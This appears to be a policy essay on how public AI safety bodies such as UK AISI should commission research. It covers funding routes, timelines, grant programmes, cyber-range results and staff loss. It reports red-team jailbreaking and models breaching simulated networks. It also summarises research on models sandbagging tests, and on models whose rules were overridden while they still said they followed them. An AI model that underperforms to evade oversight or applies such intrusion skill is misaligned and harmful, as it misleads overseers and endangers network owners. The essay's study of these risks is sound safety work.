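# How public AI safety bodies should commission and steer external research

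## What do public AI safety bodies need research for, and how can they get it?

A public AI safety body is a government institute or office that studies, tests or advises on the risks of advanced AI systems. The UK founded the first, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries with something similar. These bodies' own staff do some of the research they need, which science funders call intramural or in-house research. The rest is external research, which the body pays for or prompts and which universities, companies and non-profits carry out.

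When it set up its institute, the UK government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that a government cannot rely on AI companies' safety research alone. That research follows no common standard of quality, and some tests need secret knowledge, for example about weapons, that only a state holds. Ministers will also write poor rules for a technology that their own officials do not understand.

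The decisions that this research informs have very different deadlines. One decision is whether a model's safeguards are good enough. In the spring of 2026, UK AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem. These findings are most useful before the model is released, and there may be a few weeks to produce them.

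Advice to ministers can be needed even more urgently. On 29 November 2026, UK AISI's two directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), and he read parts of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors believed, while "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that these methods will work on more powerful systems. Nobody can commission research in a day, so whatever the directors knew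 on 29 November came from work started long before.

Standards and defences allow more time for research, though not always much. UK AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £70 million for a centre to look for cyber vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Whether that is the right split depends partly on research into what AI lets an attacker do, now and in a few years.

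### The bodies and their powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In July 2026 it moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, under a reorganisation set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). It is large for its kind. It puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, with more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for grants, and the Treasury announced another £120 million in October 2026 without saying over how many years. But it is not a regulator and lacks legal power. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. This weakness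 showed in September 2026, when the White House asked AI companies to hold new models back from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the Commerce Department, but PBS News reported in *AP sources* (2026) that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), called the centre "tiny", with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. Companies take part in US testing voluntarily. The centre is also short of money. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal year 2024, while the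 Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a centre able to handle the most extreme risks would need $67–155 million a year. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It has no power to compel companies either. It does much of its research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity, so it comes closer than the British institute to only commissioning research.

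The European Union's AI Office differs from the other bodies in its legal powers. It is part of the European Commission and had more than 125 staff in 2025, by the Commission's count. It oversees the most general AI models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026.

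### Six ways to get an answer

A public AI safety body can pursue a research question in six ways. They differ in who chooses the question, who loses out if the work fails, and when the money is paid.

With in-house research, the body chooses the question and its own staff work on it. It pays their salaries whether or not they find an answer, so it bears the whole risk of failure, but it can drop one question and start another the next day.

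A grant funds a project that the researcher proposes, usually within a theme the funder has announced. The researcher must make an honest effort and report on it, but does not have to deliver a specified result. The funder pays as the work proceeds and bears the loss if the project produces nothing useful.

A contract is a purchase in which the body specifies the work and pays when it accepts the deliverables. Under a fixed price, the supplier bears most of the risk and will charge for it. If the body agrees to cover the supplier's costs instead, the body bears that risk.

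In an ARPA-style programme, one expert programme manager designs a time-limited set of projects, chooses the teams and steers them as results come in. The model is named after the US Advanced Research Projects Agency, founded in 1958. The public body carries the risk but limits it with stage gates, which are set points at which a project must pass a test to receive more money.

In a prize challenge, the body publishes criteria and pays only after someone meets them. Entrants choose their own approach and bear nearly all the risk, because the losers are not paid for their work. The body still risks writing criteria that someone can meet without solving the problem.

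A public AI safety body can also commission a forecasting tournament, though this is a more unusual purchase. The body picks questions about future events, people or computer methods estimate the probabilities, and the organisers score those estimates against what happens. Participants usually earn money for taking part or for accuracy. The body gets probability estimates early, but bears the risk that they are wrong or too vague to act on.

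Every route takes up the time of the body's own experts, who have to write the specification, judge the proposals and understand the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this demand is high enough that UK AISI should avoid "becoming a research funder", because its technical staff are its scarcest asset. They would prefer it to work with ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, on large problems such as how to verify claims about AI systems. UK AISI would then steer the research by helping to set priorities, while a specialist funder ran the programme. Their worry is fair, but UK AISI already gives grants, and its hundred or so technical staff cannot work on every question it will need answered.

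### A yardstick for usefulness

Research is decision-relevant if it can change a choice that the body or its government faces and is available before they make that choice. Plenty of good research fails on one half or the other. A rough measure of how useful a piece of research will be to a public body is:

usefulness = chance of an answer × chance it arrives in time × chance it changes the choice × what is at stake

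Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so "chance it changes the choice" means the chance that an answer changes the choice if it arrives in time. The stakes are the gain from switching to the better choice.

Suppose a public AI safety body must advise ministers in nine months on whether they can rely on a certain safeguard. Without new evidence, it will say yes, and avoiding a mistaken yes is worth £50 million. The body can fund a deep academic study through a grant or buy a narrow test from a specialist firm. The figures below are invented.

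| | Chance of an answer | Chance it arrives in time | Chance it changes the choice | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant, decision in 9 months | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | £1.5 million |
| Contract, decision in 9 months | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | £7.2 million |
| Grant, decision in 24 months | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | £12 million |
| Contract, decision in 24 months | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | £8 million |

The deep study is much likelier to change minds, and with nine months to go it is still worth about a fifth of the narrow test. Give the body two years and the order flips. Nothing about the quality of either project has changed, only the date of the decision. (Cost is missing from the table. A body on a fixed budget would divide by price, and probably by staff time as well.)

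The £50 million doesn't affect which option is better, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. So the severity of a risk matters when choosing which question to research, but not when choosing between two routes to answering the same question.

People tend to skip the third factor, the chance that a finding will change the decision. If the ministers would say yes whatever the study found, it is useless for that decision, however good the science. Legal powers also affect this chance. Suppose UK AISI finds a model's safeguards too weak and the company disagrees. The institute can publish, try to persuade the company, or go to ministers, but it cannot order a change, so its finding is less likely to alter anything. The European Commission can order a change, so the same finding should be more useful there, at least if the Commission is willing to use its powers. Access affects the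 first factor, since without the model there may be no answer at all.

The formula also undercounts research that serves many decisions. If a body uses a test method on every new model for five years, the formula should include a term for each use and add them up, even though any one term may be small. This matters a good deal for the problem of speed.

### What nineteen months costs

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

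Now suppose a body opens a call for proposals. It takes 7 months to award the money, about what the Alignment Project, UK AISI's grant fund for alignment research, needed for its first awards. The project then runs for 12 months. The time to result, meaning the months from posing the question to having an answer the body can use, is:

7 + 12 = 19 months

19 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 5.3 doublings

2^5.3 ≈ 39

If the trend holds, models will be able to handle tasks about 39 times as long when the answer arrives as they could when the body asked the question. METR found that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, and 39 times that is roughly 1,050 hours, or six months of full-time work.

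Trends like this do change pace. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025, and growth from there to 27 hours in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months. The two figures are only loosely comparable because METR used newer, harder tasks for the later one. With a doubling every 4.2 months, the factor is 23 rather than 39. Being able to do tasks 39 times as long also doesn't make a system 39 times as dangerous. But it is hard to find a plausible rate at which the subject of the study would stay the same while the research was under way.

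The 7 months spent awarding the money deserve as much attention as the 12 months of research. If the body could award the money in one month, the result would arrive after 13 months and the factor would be about 12, so the six extra months of administration account for a bit more than a threefold change in what the models can do. Better AI tools may well help researchers finish a 12-month project sooner, but it is less clear that they will speed up an award panel.

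How much this matters depends on the kind of finding, and measurements of a single model go out of date fastest. The six hours that UK AISI's red team needed applies only to one chatbot with one set of safeguards in spring 2026, and the company began changing those safeguards as soon as it learned of the result. Comparisons between models also go out of date. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, whereas the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the newer gap holds, the results of a 19-month project on what a closed model can do for hackers would arrive a year or more after open-weight models had matched that model, and by then nobody could withdraw the open-weight models.

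Theory may last longer. A proof that a weak checker can catch a stronger system's errors under certain conditions will still be true in 19 months, but someone will have to check that new systems meet those conditions. Test methods often carry over too. Inspect, UK AISI's software for running evaluations, works on successive models, and several other national institutes use it. The tasks that such software runs become too easy as models improve, and METR had to move to harder ones for its latest measurements. Trained people carry over best, as long as they stay in the field and work somewhere the body can reach them. It cannot take that for granted, since alignment researchers have left UK AISI itself.

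A slow grant call can therefore still make sense for theory, methods and training people, which will serve many later decisions. But 19 months is too long to wait for a measurement of a model that is about to go on sale. If the body wants outsiders to do that work, it has to sign agreements with them and arrange access before it knows which model they will measure.

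## Which research should stay in-house?

A public AI safety body has good reason to do research itself when the work involves an unreleased model or secret material, when ministers need an answer within weeks, or when nobody can yet describe what the finished product should look like. It also needs to do some research so that its staff can judge other people's. It can commission much of the rest from outside researchers.

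The simplest argument for keeping research in-house is that AI companies show their unreleased models to very few outsiders. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A university team would need its own agreement with each company and would have to convince it that the model wouldn't leak. Tests that need secret knowledge of weapons are also hard to commission externally, because the people who run them must be allowed to discuss that knowledge with each other.

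In-house staff can also start immediately. In a two-week sprint, engineering, security and cyber staff at the AI Security Institute used several AI models to look for faults in a test copy of their own research platform. They fixed several of the faults, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. Collecting proposals through an open call would usually take more than two weeks, and an outside team would first have needed permission to attack a government system.

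Finally, ministers and officials can ask in-house researchers directly for help with jobs that nobody would write a contract for. Geoffrey Irving, who became UK AISI's Chief Scientist, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that within days of his arrival colleagues wanted his help with the wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024.

### Work that nobody can specify in advance

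Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves out situations that turn out to matter. Nearly every contract is incomplete to some degree, and Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, worked out the consequences. Two parties agree on what they can describe beforehand and a court could check afterwards. When something happens that the agreement doesn't cover, whoever owns the asset in question, such as a piece of software, decides what to do with it, and the other party has to bargain. Both can foresee this, so each puts less effort and money into the project than it would if it felt safe.

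Suppose, using invented figures, that a body pays a firm £400,000 to build a hacking test, and the firm keeps the software. Halfway through, a new model comes out that beats the draft test easily. The firm could toughen the test with £50,000 of extra labour. A rival would charge £250,000, because its engineers would have to learn the system first. The original firm can ask for anything up to £250,000, and if they split the difference, the body pays £150,000, three times what the change costs. They would also spend some weeks haggling. If the body's own staff were building the test, their manager could change the plan the next morning for about £50,000 in salaries.

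*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) argues that a contractor on a fixed price keeps whatever it saves, so it is tempted to cut quality wherever the contract doesn't specify it. A salaried official gains little by cutting corners, but also gains little by having a better idea. In AI testing, contracts tend to leave effort unspecified. A report that a model could not do something is only as good as the attempt to make the model do it, and a buyer can't easily tell a determined attempt from a lazy one.

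The argument for keeping research in-house is much weaker for work that a buyer *can* describe. If a body wants 5,000 people to answer a fixed questionnaire, a survey firm can run the survey under an ordinary contract and will probably do it better.

### Staff who can judge other people's research

A public AI safety body would need its own researchers even if it bought all its research. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave the standard explanation in *Absorptive Capacity*. They argued that an organisation's ability to recognise the value of new outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it, which they called absorptive capacity, depends mostly on what the organisation already knows. A company's own research therefore produces results and also makes the company better at learning from other people's results. This capacity builds on itself, so a company that neglects a field early on may later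 fail to notice what it is missing.

If an outside team sends UK AISI a proof that a certain training method keeps a model honest, someone has to recognise that the proof matters, check whether its assumptions hold for any real model, and turn it into a test or advice. An official with no training in the field could pay for a second opinion, but would still have to judge whether it was sound.

The problem is worse for a government office than for the American manufacturers Cohen and Levinthal studied. A company that misunderstands a technology eventually loses sales, but a public body can misread research for years before anything goes visibly wrong. So it should probably do a little of its own work in each field where it buys a lot of research, even where outsiders are better at it.

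### The cyber ranges of 2026

UK AISI's best-documented in-house work is a series of cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI's staff estimate that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, and the staff wrote that they could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

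They had better results to report a few weeks later, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* covered. Mythos Preview now finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and it also beat Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that had defeated it in April. (With only ten attempts each time, the rise from three to six could be luck.)

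Meanwhile UK AISI was building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the US security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on cyber defence, helped to review the security design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) belonging to the research systems' administrator.

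| Results published | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

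GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model can beat this network. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve. It is less certain that the model could beat a real company's network, because OpenAI's safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and the range lacked recent security patches. A mistake in the range's router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. UK AISI's staff deserve credit for disclosing all of this in their technical report, but the router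 fault shows that in-house teams still make mistakes even with a specialist partner and an expert reviewer.

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. OpenAI launched the model a few days later, and UK AISI published on 1 December. Staff could finish the testing in four days only because they had already spent five months building the range and had an arrangement with OpenAI. A grant holder starting from nothing in November would have had neither the range nor the arrangement.

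But five months is a long time too. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can handle grows during construction by a factor of:

2^(5 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 2.6

Henry de Zoete, one of UK AISI's two directors, wrote when the results came out, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Both new models won every completed run on first use, so the success rate can no longer be used to distinguish strong models from stronger ones, though speed and cost still can. The staff could also add defenders to the range. They have already reused older work, drawing partly on UK AISI's longer ranges to compare open-weight and closed models.

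Model usage for twelve runs at the median price comes to about $2,000, very little compared with the salaries of the people who built the range. A body with more money but the same number of engineers would not have had its answer much sooner.

The NCSC was also ready to use the result. It had seen the design before the test and, when UK AISI published, urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. An outside team could have built an equally good range, since SpecterOps built part of this one. But that team would have found it harder to get the model before launch with its safeguards off.

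### The persuasion experiments

The case for keeping UK AISI's persuasion research in-house is weaker. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations to test whether AI systems persuade better than skilled humans. In the first, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on UK policy, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic instead.

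The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary members of the public did. They beat the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. About eight hours of coaching did not reliably help the debaters, but the AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished when it had to write messages of human length at human speed. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

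The slowed-down condition is the most useful to a government because it suggests that the advantage comes largely from how much information the AI can put into a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already found, with 76,977 participants and 19 models, that telling a model to fill its messages with facts and evidence persuaded people more than any other strategy they tried. This instruction also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

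The work was fairly quick. The 2025 experiments included the leading models of May 2025, and the paper came out that July. The 2026 experiments included Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and that paper came out in June, so at most about four months passed between testing that model and publishing. Planning and earlier experiments will have added to the total time.

A university could probably have done all this under a grant or contract. The researchers used commercial models, so they did not need early access, and nothing about the experiments was secret. They also preregistered the four 2026 experiments, fixing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, and a preregistration is similar to a contract specification. The order of the experiments would have been harder to specify in a contract in advance, because the coaching experiment made sense only once the debaters had lost.

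Universities did some of this research. Three of the 2026 paper's eight authors, including the lead author, hold posts at both UK AISI and the University of Oxford, and others work at Stanford and the London School of Economics. The choice between in-house and external is therefore less sharp for research like this.

### Pay, people and politics

In-house research needs staff who are in high demand elsewhere. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with drawing top technical people into government "despite offering lower salaries than the private sector". But an engineer who spends five months on a cyber range can't use that time to build something else or read grant proposals.

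A small staff can also pursue only a few ideas. Suppose that each of several approaches to a problem has an independent 10% chance of working. A team that tries three of them has a 27% chance that at least one works:

1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 0.27

With fifteen approaches spread over outside groups, the chance that at least one works rises to 79%. Real approaches aren't independent, and people who share an office and a manager tend to choose similar ones, so the true chance for a single team is probably below 27%. Irving thinks groupthink and shared culture keep safety research at AI companies within a narrow range. The AI Security Institute recruits senior staff from those companies and could easily develop the same problem. A narrow range matters little for a measurement, where one good answer is enough, but it matters a lot for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people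 intend, because nobody knows which approach will work.

In-house research is also more exposed to politics than external research. When the government renamed the institute, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. A minister can quickly redirect in-house research this way, whereas a university with a signed three-year grant can usually finish its project.

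Parliament also makes demands. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete asking for urgent arrangements to meet the institute, after its July request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. MPs should ask questions about publicly funded work, but answering them takes up senior staff's time. The more serious danger is that government researchers will hesitate to publish findings that embarrass their minister, or will stop publishing at all, as the US centre did.

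### Evidence from the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, spends roughly a tenth of its budget on its own laboratories and more than four-fifths on outside researchers. It is hard to tell from their results whether in-house research works better, because scientists are not assigned to the two groups at random and the NIH funds the groups differently. It judges its own scientists mainly on their work over the previous few years, while outsiders usually have to propose a project and win a competition. Any difference in results could therefore come from the place, the people or the funding rules.

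*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared NIH grant holders with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that backs people rather than projects and tolerates early failure. The charity's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate. Most of them work at universities, so it seems a funder can give researchers the freedom of a good in-house laboratory without employing them in one.

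The study's findings apply fairly well to long-term alignment research but poorly to testing, because it counted influential papers over years of a career, which doesn't show who can answer a minister's question within days. Biomedical researchers, unlike many AI testers, also rarely need a company's permission to examine what they study.

### The founding of Resolution

In 2026 UK AISI lost its Chief Scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and several of its alignment researchers to a new non-profit. Irving had joined from Google DeepMind in April 2024, and the alignment team he and his colleagues built also ran the Alignment Project, UK AISI's grant fund. Clark reported in *Import AI 461* that Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau launched the non-profit, called Sequent, in June 2026, and that other members of the team would follow. Their partners came from Timaeus, a research group that studies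 the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They later renamed the organisation Resolution.

Resolution's founders want stronger reasons to expect that an AI system will behave well in situations nobody can test beforehand. They plan to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once, use AI heavily to speed up the work, and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Their main base is in Berkeley, California, and some researchers work from London and Melbourne.

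Resolution initially hoped to raise $100–150 million. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave it $160 million, of which $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. Resolution reports that the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. At any recent exchange rate, the base grant alone exceeds UK AISI's annual funding of £66 million, though Resolution will presumably spend it over several years.

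The people involved have not presented this as a verdict on government research. Irving says he is leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco area. He calls UK AISI his favourite job to date, thinks government friction there has in many ways eased, and urges experienced researchers to apply for his old post. The founders argue at length for independence from AI companies, because they may need to "yell" if they find that alignment is very hard, and because they think safety teams inside companies drift towards the same few ideas. A public body could also offer the freedom to speak out and to pursue different ideas, at least in principle.

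The case does show how quickly a public body can lose expertise. Grossman and Hart's argument for ownership covers software, data and test networks, all of which stayed with UK AISI, but not researchers' knowledge, which they take with them. People in a small team also tend to leave together. If six specialists each had an independent 50% chance of leaving within two years, the chance of losing all six would be 1 in 64. The risk is far higher once one of them starts a new organisation and recruits the others.

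Higher pay would help, but a public body is unlikely to compete successfully for researchers on pay alone. Resolution's founders say they pay well above the norms for non-profits and universities, and even they won't match the shares that AI companies offer. They also admit that experienced researchers are scarce and that they may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as everyone else.

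A body can prepare for departures more easily than it can prevent them. Joint posts like those of the persuasion researchers let people keep an academic career while working for the government. Irving will stay on as an adviser, so UK AISI will keep some of his knowledge and most of his contacts. Resolution's founders intend to publish openly by default, so UK AISI should be able to read most of what its former staff discover. But it can't tell them what to work on, and it will need someone on staff who understands the proofs.

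## What do open grant calls deliver, and how fast?

UK AISI has run three open grant calls since 2024, in which researchers proposed projects and reviewers chose among them. The calls attracted well over a thousand applications, but very little of the research they funded has been published so far. This is partly because most of the money went out only in February 2026, and partly because grant calls are slow.

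### From announcement to result

UK AISI published its clearest timetable for the Challenge Fund, which opened on 5 March 2025 to academics and non-profits anywhere in the world. According to UK AISI's *Grants* page, applicants first submitted a statement of eligibility and an expression of interest, which staff screened within two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants then spent about two weeks writing a full application with help from a "research sponsor" on UK AISI's staff. UK AISI decided within four weeks, and projects began within two weeks of both sides signing a grant agreement.

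That makes eight to ten weeks from the first form to a decision. In *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the UK government promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks of the fund's opening, which would have been by 28 May. But UK AISI was still planning a webinar for would-be applicants on 12 June. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public tenders, gives a closing date of 1 August 2025 and a start date of 1 April 2026, almost 13 months after the launch. It also lists 1 April 2026 as the end date, so that date may only be a placeholder. The published timetable ran from each applicant's submission, so early applicants may have started much sooner.

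Several delays fall outside any such timetable. Officials have to secure a budget and agree terms before they can announce a call. Once a university has signed, it often has to advertise for a researcher, who may have to work out a notice period elsewhere. UK AISI pays monthly in arrears against milestones, and only exceptionally in advance, so a small non-profit needs enough cash to cover the first salaries itself. Then comes the research. If everything runs to schedule, nobody needs hiring and the project lasts a year, the time from first form to result is roughly:

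2.5 months to decide + 0.5 to start + 12 of research = 15 months

Open calls also take up applicants' time. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of Australian researchers who had applied to the country's main medical research funder. A new proposal took an average of 38 working days to prepare. The 3,727 proposals in that round took an estimated 550 working years in total, and about four in five were not funded.

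A short first stage avoids much of this waste. UK AISI's largest call, the Alignment Project, received over 800 applications and asked only 101 applicants for a full proposal. If a first-stage form takes 3 days and a full proposal takes 20 (both figures are guesses), the applications took about 4,400 days, or 20 working years. Full proposals from all 800 applicants would have taken about 73 working years.

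### UK AISI's three programmes

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Awards | planned for February 2025 | promised within 12 weeks | February 2026 |
| Money | £4 million, of £8.5 million planned | £5 million | £15 million at launch, £27 million by the awards |
| Size of grant | up to £200,000 | £50,000–200,000 | £50,000–1 million |
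| Applications | over 300 | not known | over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | not known | 101 |
| Projects funded | 20 | not known | 60 |
| Known outputs | none traced | none traced | at least two papers, September 2026 |

The Systemic Safety Grants funded research on what happens when AI spreads through hospitals, banks, power grids and other systems that society depends on. The UK government announced the programme in May 2024 in *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024). It opened for proposals that autumn with a deadline of 26 November, and Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gave February 2025 as the planned date for awards. Nine months from announcement to awards is not very fast, although only about three of those months came after the deadline. More than 150 reviewers helped choose the 20 winners.

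These were 12-month seed grants, with larger awards planned for later rounds, according to *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at the University of Cambridge. Projects that started on time should have finished in early 2026, about 21 months after the announcement. Yet it is hard to find a published result that credits the programme, or any sign of the larger awards. Some papers may have appeared without naming it. The AI Security Institute also had goals for the first phase that a list of papers wouldn't show, such as building a wider community of researchers. Even so, after spending £4 million on understanding the risks in key sectors, the government should be able to show what it learned.

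The Challenge Fund is even harder to assess because UK AISI does not appear to have published a list of winners. Its £5 million would pay for at least 25 projects on subjects such as AI misuse and human oversight.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the Alignment Project, which drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. They then worked with the 101 shortlisted applicants on plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final choice. Money from governments, charities and AI companies let UK AISI award far more than the £15 million it started with.

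### The second round

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which announced the 60 awards, said that a second round would open in summer 2026. In March, the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still told researchers to expect this round. By mid-August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* had replaced that notice with one saying "We are unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", and added that the institute expected to run other academic grant programmes. No new call seems to have opened by the start of December.

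UK AISI has given no public reason. The alignment team ran the fund, and Irving and several colleagues began leaving for Resolution in June, so the team may have had too few people to run a second round. A change of priorities or a budget decision would fit the dates equally well.

Whatever the reason, some researchers will have spent the spring preparing for a call that never opened. A university department considering hiring an alignment researcher now has less reason to believe that UK funding will be available in two years. A funder can probably recover from doing this once or twice, but researchers will put less work into preparing for the next call it announces.

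### What the grants have produced so far

Two papers from September 2026 acknowledge Alignment Project funding. One, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), is theoretical. It applies mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker doesn't, to an AI agent with hidden abilities and aims. The agent can fail a test on purpose, which safety researchers call sandbagging, but it cannot pass a test that is beyond its abilities.

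In the main example, the right action is a number θ that depends on the circumstances, and the AI chooses an action *a*. The human loses (*a* − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The AI's target is θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. A company tests the AI and then decides which actions to permit.

If more capable models have smaller biases, the company can give more freedom to models that score well, and capable models have no reason to hide their ability. The company then does as well as if it had known each model's ability and bias from the start. If more capable models have larger biases, the company would like to put tighter limits on the models that score highest, but those models would respond by failing the test. The best the company can do is give every model the same permissions, so the test is useless for this purpose.

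This is relevant to UK AISI's work because governments and companies want to use test scores to decide how much freedom a model should have. But researchers still have to find out which case real models fall into, and whether they sandbag as cleverly as the theory allows. Bergemann and colleagues call the paper preliminary and its examples deliberately stylised.

The other paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), is closer to something a tester could use now. It examines a method that developers hope will give models good motives. After a model's basic training on text, and before it learns to act as an assistant, the developer trains it on documents that describe how a well-behaved AI acts and why. Coefficient Giving also paid for part of this work.

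The experiment used a made-up shipping business in which the model picks one of five ships for a voyage. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, while others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In later tasks where the motives conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time.

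They then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet the two versions were much alike in conversation. Both could recite the rules and said they preferred rules to profit.

The method also generalized poorly to rules that the later training did not demonstrate. In one test, the later examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on text about the charter. This is an improvement, but still too unreliable for a safeguard.

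A public AI safety body should watch what a model does when its motives conflict, because asking about its principles can be misleading. However, the business was fictional, and Baines and colleagues warn that AI companies may use the method differently. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the main experiments, came out in July 2025, the same month the Alignment Project opened.

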